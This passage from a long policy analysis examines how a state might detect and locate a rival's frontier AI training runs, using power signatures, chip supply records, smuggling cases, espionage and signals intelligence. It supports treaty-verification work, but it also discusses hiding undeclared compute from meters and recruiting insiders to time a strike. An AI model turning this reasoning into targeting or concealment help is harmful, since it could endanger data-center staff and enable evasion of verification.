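where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else. A meter shows only P. The energy per operation depends on the data, the chip's voltage and the precision of the numbers, all of which the operator controls. Twice as many operations at half the energy each produce exactly the same reading.

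Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared work could go undetected by a perfect energy meter on Nvidia's A100 chips. The upper bound was 1.16 times what the machine could do in the same period at its declared precision. It can exceed 1 because hidden work at lower precision runs faster. That bound may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work, the upper bound fell to 0.059. An attacker can't carry out those checks, so it would be unwise to estimate a run's progress from its electricity use.

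### Smoothed and mixed loads

The signal may also be fading because AI companies have good reasons other than secrecy to smooth their power consumption. Large swings can damage generators and destabilize the grid, so utilities limit how quickly a customer's load may change. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways of doing so. Software can give the chips pointless calculations whenever their power drops. Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their own power above a set minimum. In a simulation with a high minimum, this raised energy use by 10.5%. Batteries in the racks can charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks, which wastes much less energy but costs more to install. The GB200 feature still leaves variations of at least 20% of the chip's rated power, so Choukse and colleagues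 recommend combining it with batteries. *EasyRider* claims that its power supply would spread an abrupt 80% drop over tens of seconds.

An inspector could place the meter between the batteries and the chips, but someone outside the fence could measure only the signal that remains after smoothing. A strong, regular swing in a large site's power draw is therefore decent evidence of a synchronized job. Its absence is weak evidence that no training is happening, and will become weaker as more operators install smoothing equipment.

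Reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of post-training, makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computation. Some systems generate attempts on one group of chips while another group updates the weights. From outside, most of such a cluster might look as if it were serving customers, except that its workload need not fall at night. Neither of the two detection studies tests reinforcement learning, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explicitly excludes training without synchronized iterations.

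The most worrying projects may not resemble a classic pre-training run, so even a perfect detector of pre-training could miss the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter.

### Clues from the site itself

If the electricity record is unavailable or ambiguous, an analyst might look for equipment that only a training site needs, the most promising being the fast network that connects the chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network at a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips and 150 MW of power across five buildings. Each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the other chips, four times the capacity of its connection for general traffic.

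All this cabling and switching equipment is indoors, where satellites cannot see it, although purchase records or an employee might reveal it. Even then, the equipment would show only what the site can do. Ardestani and colleagues say the cluster can run either training or inference. Meta planned its power supply around pre-training because that is the most demanding job, but the cluster may also run other jobs.

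An analyst judging the same site by its building might have taken it for ordinary cloud computing, because it lacks the special outdoor liquid-cooling equipment they might expect of a frontier cluster. It is one of Meta's traditional data centers, with air cooling and no central supply of chilled water for the chips. The GB200s need liquid cooling, so Meta put extra racks beside them that pass the heat from the liquid to the air in the hall.

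Limited backup power is another possible clue that a site is used for training. A training run can resume from a checkpoint after a power failure, whereas customers notice immediately when a service goes down, so a company might reasonably buy fewer generators for a training site. The limited backup power that Epoch AI has noticed at the largest AI sites is consistent with this. But a company can also save money on generators at an inference site by sending users' requests to another data center during a failure, or it may still be waiting for generators to arrive. Few generators beside a very large data center should therefore shift an analyst's opinion only slightly toward training.

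In *Are you secretly training AI?*, a theoretical student project from 2024, Cankaya argues that weak clues can be combined to detect large training operations. An operator might mask one signature, he suggests, but would struggle to mask power, cooling and hardware together. The argument is persuasive for finding a large site but less so for identifying training, because most of these signatures result from high power use. A site that uses 150 MW will have a big substation, extensive cooling and a hot roof whatever its chips are doing, so these are not three independent signs of training.

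### What a pause could reveal

OpenAI announced pauses in training in August and September 2026. Anyone who was recording the power or heat of the relevant sites at the time can check whether the pauses were detectable. If the chips stood idle, the load should have fallen enough to show in hourly electricity records, and some of the cooling equipment should have looked colder from above. If OpenAI gave the chips other work, total power might hardly have changed. Only a fast meter could then have detected that the regular power swings of training had stopped, and only if smoothing equipment had not already removed them.

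The most convincing result would be an analyst's written finding that training had stopped, dated before OpenAI announced it. Once the dates are public, an analyst can easily find a dip that fits them, and maintenance, a broken transformer or a cool week can also cause a dip at a data center.

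## What do chip shipments, smuggling cases and equipment orders reveal?

An analyst who can't tell from outside what a data center's chips are doing may still find out how many chips went in, what kind they are and who paid for them. An accelerator passes through several companies and usually crosses at least one border on its way to the data center, and most of these steps leave a record. The early records cover nearly every chip in the world but don't give a final address. Some later records name a site or a buyer, but only for a very small share of chips.

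| Step | Main record | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Sales of logic chips and memory | How many accelerators could exist |
| Packaging | Capacity and orders at a few plants | A second check on the total |
| Server assembly | Chip designers' revenue, assemblers' invoices | The first buyer, often not the user |
| Export license | Application to the exporting government | The declared user and country |
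| Customs | Product code, value, countries | Flows between countries |
| Resale | Private contracts and messages | Little until someone investigates |
| Installation | Company filings, tenders, inspections | Sometimes an owner or a site |

### Counting chips at the source

A few companies supply almost the whole industry, so outsiders can estimate its total output. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the part of an accelerator that calculates, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. Each model of accelerator needs a known amount of memory and packaging, so the supply of these components limits how many accelerators anyone can build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much of these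 components the leading chip designers use. Comparing those figures with industry estimates of supply provides a check on the number of chips sold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

The method also works for Huawei, but less precisely, because Huawei publishes much less than Nvidia. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put Huawei's production at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a total of 1.31 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate 1.25 million. The two totals differ by less than 5%, though they may rely on some of the same industry sources.

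For American chips, the designers' revenue is the best starting point. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, and checks them against the companies' total investment. Press reports of single orders can be much less reliable. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the Stargate site in Abilene. Epoch AI points out that such chips typically cost less than $50,000 each, including racks and networking, so the order should have cost about $20 billion.

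Some owners publish enough to test the estimates. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. If it retired none in between, the additions work out at:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

Epoch AI's method for estimating power from server specifications gives 1,454 watts for an H100, which is very close. A foreign government could therefore be fairly sure of the size and type of CoreWeave's fleet. But these figures cover the whole company and don't show how many of the GPUs are in any one building.

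Export license applications are more specific because they name the intended user, though smugglers either file none or file false ones. Applications go to the exporting government, so US officials can read them but most outsiders can't. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, a recent US rule requires applicants seeking to sell chips to China to certify that the sale won't reduce the supply for American customers.

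### Owners without addresses

Epoch AI has traced the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips to named companies, out of 20.2 million worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million or so to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They call these units chips, but the number of physical chips can be very different. For example, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls, and these equal only about 224,000 H100s. A single B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

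The 1.12 million attributed to China is a single total that combines foreign chips Chinese companies bought through official channels with all of Huawei's output. The 3.36 million belonging to others includes the holdings of dozens of small cloud companies, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities.

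Epoch AI's estimates of who owns chips don't show which countries the chips are in, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. The estimates also count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use, but these combine research, training and inference. A rival could use them to learn roughly how much computing power OpenAI has, but not how much any one training run uses.

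The totals also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, a tenth of the 20.2 million total.

### Following chips across borders

Customs records can at least narrow the search to a country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from these records and domestic production that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

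The raw data are messier than these percentages suggest, because customs codes cover broad classes of goods. A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis focuses on three codes that cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other across the three codes. But the United States put most of it under one code, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two. An analyst who tracked a single code would therefore get very different figures from the two countries' statistics.

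A sudden change in trade can raise suspicion without showing what caused it. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the March 2024 figure. That category includes notebooks as well as servers. Even if most of the increase was AI servers, they could have been for Malaysia's own new data centers or on their way to China.

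Comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade gives a stronger clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap could also come from servers made in Malaysia and sold through a third country, which China may count as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia counts them as exports elsewhere. Even if the whole gap was smuggled chips, national totals would not show who received them.

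Billing addresses can be even more misleading. Fortune (2025) reports that 18% of Nvidia's revenue was billed to customers in Singapore, but only 1 to 2% came from goods shipped there. An analyst who located chips by billing address would greatly overestimate the number in Singapore, because most of them went elsewhere.

### What smuggling cases uncover

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China do not include smuggled ones, which leaves an obvious gap in any estimate of what the country could train. Smuggling investigations are the best public evidence of what happens to chips after their first sale.

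The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In 2026 the US Justice Department charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment alleges that the servers went to a front company that could neither store nor use so many, and that brokers sent most of them to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. No court has yet tested these allegations.

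By the time the public learned of the scheme, the chips from those two months could have completed a training run. An intelligence service might get a warning months before journalists do, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment. But the hold concerned a suspicious buyer, and knowing about the buyer does not by itself show which building in China received the servers.

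Other American cases involve far fewer chips. The plea deal in the case against Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. Another case, involving Janford Realtor, concerns 400 of the older A100s. Investigators often have to piece these schemes together from private communications. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes such messages from cases involving China and Russia. To convict a smuggler, a prosecutor has to prove an illegal export but usually doesn't need to find where the chips ended up. This may be one reason public cases contain much more information about brokers than about data centers.

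### How many chips reached China?

Researchers who want a national total have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has caught. Three public estimates use similar methods.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. It multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain, so the 90% range is about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended the estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

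Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. One of Epoch AI's two estimation methods follows CNAS in multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor, but adjusts for chips that buyers import without going through the gray market. This method gives a median of 700,000.

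The other starts with a list of alleged diversions, which adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scales up the result by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. This assumption rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Without the discounts, the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80%, and 2.8 million at 10%. After all adjustments, the median estimate is 530,000.

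The two methods give overlapping estimates, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both. Epoch AI also combines the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledges narrows the range. Some of the extra precision therefore comes from the averaging rather than from better evidence.

A single investigation can change these totals substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, after the news about Supermicro. The Supermicro case and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up almost 90% of Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

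This uncertainty may not matter much to a state that wants to know whether China has enough chips for a large training run, because legal purchases and domestic production already amount to more than a million H100-equivalents. It matters more to an attacker who wants to know whether a rival could replace a destroyed cluster, since a reserve of 1.6 million H100-equivalents could replace far more lost capacity than one of 290,000.

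National totals also omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates these at about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than a third of the 2.8 million it thinks China can access. Distance seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk thinks the communication delay probably would. The chips in a training run exchange results mainly with each other, so it matters little if the engineers are in another country. A Chinese company's most important run could therefore be in Southeast Asia, on chips owned by an American company.

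### Can anyone check where a chip is?

The most direct solution would be to check on chips after their sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that there is no evidence of diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. The weight argument applies better to a full rack than to the goods in some smuggling cases. CNAS cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which would be 300 separate machines at eight chips per server.

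Nvidia inspects some customers' sites, and a physical count can reveal that chips are missing. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalog of the company's servers accounted for only about 86,000, according to figures that Epoch AI quotes. The gap is grounds for suspicion, and Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 among its alleged diversions. But the count can't show where those GPUs were. They could have been in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

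Researchers and lawmakers have proposed more systematic checks. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. In the US Congress, supporters of a bill called the Chip Security Act want exported AI chips to have a built-in means of confirming where they are. One way to do this is for a chip to answer a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away:

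300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Timing a chip's replies to several servers would narrow down its location, but unpredictable network delays make it hard to identify the building. The method could still show that a chip sold to Malaysia had left the country. If the chip stopped replying, its maker would know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone. Location checks on American chips would also provide no information about a cluster of Huawei chips.

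*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to locate existing chips by combining supply chain tracking with mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. If a coalition that included the rival would need all these methods, shipping records are unlikely to be enough for an attacker working alone.

### Tenders and equipment orders

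Purchases by public institutions sometimes reveal the end user. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

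This is much more specific than a national estimate, because an analyst can name the institution that bought the chips and start looking for its computer rooms. But 56 chips would fill only seven standard servers, and $13.4 million is less than half a percent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A company building a secret frontier cluster would also have good reason to avoid issuing a public tender for it.

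Construction plans can involve far more chips. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. The companies needed US licenses to buy these chips legally, but had not received any. If they obtained all the chips, they would have about 3,200 per site on average, far too few for a frontier run, though a few sites might hold most of them. The plans identify places worth watching, but companies may also announce ambitious plans to attract investors or win local approval, so counting all 115,000 chips as installed could overstate what the sites hold.

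A large order for power or cooling equipment could reveal a site while it is still under construction, earlier than chip shipments would. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 only about five weeks passed between Nvidia recording a sale and CoreWeave putting the chips into service. CoreWeave said it had deployed over 50,000 chips within weeks of gaining access to a data center. Constructing the building takes far longer, and its operator has to order transformers and chillers, and turbines if the site will generate its own power, well before the chips arrive.

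Orders for large transformers and chillers are weak evidence of what a site is for, since smelters also need large transformers and ordinary data centers need chillers. An unusually large order for optical cable and switches may be more informative, because it would suggest that the buyer wanted the chips to work together, though not necessarily on training.

Trade statistics don't show these orders individually. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to sort detailed US import codes by whether the goods are used to build or run AI infrastructure. By this measure, such goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown by 73% since 2023, while other imports grew by 3%. These figures are good evidence of a national construction boom. But a transformer has the same product code whether it is bought for a data center or a hospital, and import data omit transformers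 that a country makes itself.

The supplier's order book would be much more useful, since it lists the customer, the delivery address and the date. Suppliers keep such records private, so a foreign government would probably have to steal them or find someone willing to talk. Reporters seem to have found people willing to talk about DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports, which came from people familiar with the project, identified the developer, the chip supplier, the region and an approximate opening date well over a year in advance.

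## What can spies, hackers and intercepted communications add?

Satellite images and shipping records rarely reveal the facts that matter most before a strike: which model the rival is training, at which site, when the run started and will finish, and where the company keeps copies of the model. To learn them, an attacker would need sources like the people who told reporters about DeepSeek's plans.

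### Who knows these things?

Few employees know all of these details. A researcher who helps design the model knows roughly when it should be ready, but may submit work through software without learning which building runs it. The engineers who operate the cluster know the building and the start date, but may know the model only by a code name. At a cloud company, the staff who handle large accounts know how many chips a customer has reserved and until when. Contractors who replace servers and cables see the hall and the hardware. An engineer at the local utility knows how much power the site uses but has no need to know what it is for. Unless a spy recruits someone senior, getting a complete picture will probably require two or three sources in different organizations.

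There is no public count of these people. A reasonable guess is that thousands at a large American laboratory know that a big run is under way, and that a few hundred at most could name both the site and the expected finish. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of telling a foreign service in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people talks is

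1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 5% for 50 people, 26% for 300 and 86% for 2,000. A competent service would beat these odds by looking for the people most likely to talk.

Most of the security research is about protecting model weights rather than information about training sites. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, a focus it chose partly because weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture, the design that exists before training begins. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and most employees can use them through software that doesn't allow copying. Many more people need to know the architecture, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. A site's name and a date would be even easier to take out this way.

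Strong protection for the weights might therefore do little to keep the training schedule secret. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, says that even the strictest measures would affect only small groups who work directly on the frontier models. Other staff could still discuss when a training run will finish.

AI companies expect foreign services to approach their staff. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI's training sessions include the story of a spy who brought a child to a playground to befriend an employee there. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. The leading laboratories have quickly hired thousands of people, many of whom move between competitors. One security consultant told the newspaper that for every spy a company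 catches there are half a dozen more, but he sells threat assessments and gave no evidence for the ratio.

States have paid insiders at technology companies before. In 2022 an American jury found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### What the known cases would have revealed

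The best-documented theft from an AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began copying confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He was still at Google in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his start-up, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

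Ding took more than 2,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists their subjects as Google's TPU and GPU systems, its custom network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival would have learned a lot from them about building a cluster like Google's, and they might have helped an analyst judge how easily Google could move a job from one cluster to another. But the subjects don't include a list of sites or a training schedule, so an attacker would still not have known where to aim.

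It is also unclear whom the theft was meant to benefit. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says he is appealing.

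Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government nevertheless imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding. Investigators had Ding's files, his pitches to investors and his application to a Chinese government talent program, but the judge still found the link to Beijing unproven. An analyst who wants to know who a foreign data center is training a model for will usually have much less evidence.

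A more recent case at OpenAI came closer to what an attacker would want. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) accuses an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding it there about two days earlier. Meetings in that room often covered the company's unpublished technical progress, strategic decisions and dealings with governments.

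Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings during September, used AI to transcribe them and uploaded some of the audio to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of the *Financial Times*' reporting, reports more than 160 hours of recordings over about three weeks. If that is right, OpenAI found the last recorder within two days but missed weeks of earlier recording.

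Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. He is charged with illegal interception, but not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes a defense motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of either uncharged offense. Prosecutors allege that he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, and they dispute the assumption that their investigation is complete.

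The public allegations include a recorded meeting with a foreign government and a photographed agreement with another company, but no training schedule. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that Alfozan allegedly asked a company tool for building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars, which sound like details of offices rather than data centers. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights, but an executive can reveal a training run's finishing date in a single remark.

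OpenAI had an earlier breach, in 2023, that it did not report to the authorities. It judged that the attacker acted alone and had no links to a foreign government, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. OpenAI may well have been right, but a company is poorly placed to rule out a foreign intelligence service posing as a lone hacker. There is no full public account of what the intruder saw, so outsiders can't tell whether it included sites or schedules. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents. The known cases are therefore those a company both noticed and disclosed, and the most successful operations are the least likely to be among them.

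### Access through the data center

A spy can also approach the machines in person. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, worry about colocation, in which several companies rent racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. They say it accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A Chinese company's servers can stand inches from an American company's, and landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor. Short-term contractors also come in to replace parts. Any of these tenants or contractors might plant a device or swap a component for an altered one.

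Shah and Feldman describe an opportunity for tenants to spy on AI companies but cite no case of one doing so. The opportunity is smaller for the largest training runs, which tend to happen at sites one company occupies or controls. It may be greater for copies of finished models, which a company might store in many rented locations to serve customers nearby. The access works in both directions, since Chinese companies are also putting capacity into Southeast Asia.

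Spies can also collect intelligence through a data center's equipment and suppliers. IAPS warns that someone could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before the operator installs them, and considers Chinese-made components especially risky. According to Shah and Feldman, the US Commerce Department drafted restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026. A supplier may also learn something useful without tampering, because an installer or a maintenance company already knows the address, the capacity and the date of the work.

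How much of this a state could do depends on its resources. RAND sorts attackers into five categories by capability and proposes a matching security level for each. The lowest level should stop hobbyists and untargeted attacks, and the highest should withstand the best espionage organizations, which AI Frontiers describes as having 1,000 people or more. Such organizations could hack a laboratory, recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware at the same time, for years if necessary. RAND's ratings of what each category can do are rough averages of expert opinion, so they are better for comparing attackers than for predicting whether a particular operation would succeed.

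A great power considering a missile strike would surely give spying on the target the highest priority, which puts it in RAND's top category of attacker. IAPS judges that the AI data centers now under construction are not on track to resist such attackers. It also says that Chinese state hackers have stayed in important American networks for months or years before anyone noticed. In that time, a hacker could read the calendars, maintenance requests and invoices that reveal where a run is taking place and when it should end. A hacker with that much access might also be able to sabotage the run, which would reduce the state's need for a missile strike.

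### What intercepted communications could show

Hardly anyone has written publicly about signals intelligence against AI training, so outsiders have to infer its value from how training works. The amount of data that leaves a site is one possible clue. Scher and Thiergart propose, as a treaty measure, limiting the outside connections of groups of chips so that they could still send out text but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The proposal relies on a very large difference in traffic. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and two sites send each other a two-byte update for every weight once a minute:

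1 trillion × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 267 gigabits per second

A site that sends its users a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times less.

A steady flow of hundreds of gigabits per second between two sites would therefore be a good reason to look for a run split between them. But cloud companies also move backups, video and training data between their sites, so such a flow wouldn't prove that a run is under way. If the two sites exchanged updates only once an hour, the average would fall to about 4 gigabits per second, which might not stand out from ordinary traffic. A run that fits in one building doesn't need to send updates outside.

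Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the model's name or copying its weights from the line, but it often leaves the timing, the volume and the two ends of the connection visible. The same applies to people's calls and messages. If a laboratory's cluster engineers keep contacting one data center in the middle of the night, something important is probably running there. To notice this, the intelligence service has to know who the cluster engineers are.

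For this reason, signals intelligence is better at confirming a suspicion than at searching for a site. Suppose a certain pattern of traffic appears at 90% of sites that host a frontier run and at 5% of other large data centers. If a state has 100 candidate sites and only one hosts the run, about five of the others will show the pattern, so any one site with the pattern has only about a 15% chance of hosting the run. If a human source has already raised a site's chance to 50%, the same pattern raises it to about 95%.

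Content is much more valuable, and spies can get around encryption by collecting the words before they are encrypted, using a hacked laptop or a microphone in a meeting room. IAPS adds that attackers can measure the electromagnetic emissions of hardware to infer secrets such as encryption keys, and that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. Taking these measurements, like placing an on-site power sensor, usually requires an insider or a neighbor.

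### How far to trust a report

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well for verifying treaties. An inspector can question many employees openly and compare their answers, while a spy usually has one or two sources and no safe way to check their claims with the sources' colleagues. And an engineer who would gladly tell an inspector that her company was violating a treaty may not want to help a foreign government bomb her workplace.

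Sources who do talk can be wrong for several reasons. A source paid per report has a reason to invent something when he runs out of real information. A contractor may believe and repeat office gossip about what a hall is for. If the rival discovers an agent, it can leave him in place and feed him a false location or a finishing date later than the real one, and his earlier accurate reports will make the lie more convincing.

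Even an accurate report can soon lose its value. If a run lasts 90 days and information from its first day takes 60 days to reach the officials who must decide, only a third of the run is left. A schedule can also change after someone steals it. An accurate copy of OpenAI's plans from July 2026 would have been out of date by September, because the company paused training twice in the meantime.

A claim about DeepSeek in February 2026 illustrates several of these problems. A senior US official said the company had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy, and that the chips were probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official declined to say how the government knew this. The claim is unusually specific for a public statement because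 it links a model to a type of chip and a region. But the model was due for release as soon as the following week, so most of the training was presumably over. Inner Mongolia also covers more than a million square kilometers, and DeepSeek reportedly plans a second site there, which later reports could easily confuse with the first.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the official was relying on an engineer, an intercept or a shipping record. Other claims about DeepSeek's chips have the same weakness. Asia Times recounts another unnamed official's accusation that the company sought Nvidia chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The Decoder summarizes a report, also from unnamed sources, that dealers dismantled servers and reassembled them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" this allegedly involved. Some of these accounts may have begun with the same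 person, so they may support one another less than they seem to.

The official's silence may have protected someone, because acting on secret information can expose whoever supplied it. If only 30 people knew both the site and the finishing date, a strike just before that date would leave the rival with 30 suspects. AI companies already have good tools for narrowing such a list. OpenAI says it used its own models to work out which employee had planted the recorder in its conference room, and a camera it then installed allegedly caught him checking behind the television. The attacker could thus lose its best source just when it needed to know whether the run had stopped. Trying to persuade allies that the strike was justified could also expose the source, since the most convincing evidence is likely to reveal the most about where it came from.

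### How well do the two countries understand each other's programs?

American officials say publicly that Chinese AI is a high priority, but they rarely say how much they know about it. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that tracking new technologies had been his top priority since he took office, according to a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như "vũ khí hạt nhân"*. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March called China the most capable competitor in AI. Neither statement shows whether the agencies could name the site of a particular training run.

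Carlos Perez, an analyst at the security company TrustedSec, is more doubtful. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, he says that China operates models it hasn't released and that "we have limited visibility into their true capabilities", so the gap between the two countries could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Perez works in the private sector and may not know what the agencies know, but his point about unreleased models is sound, because a benchmark can measure only a model that outsiders can use. An attacker would be most interested in a model that isn't finished.

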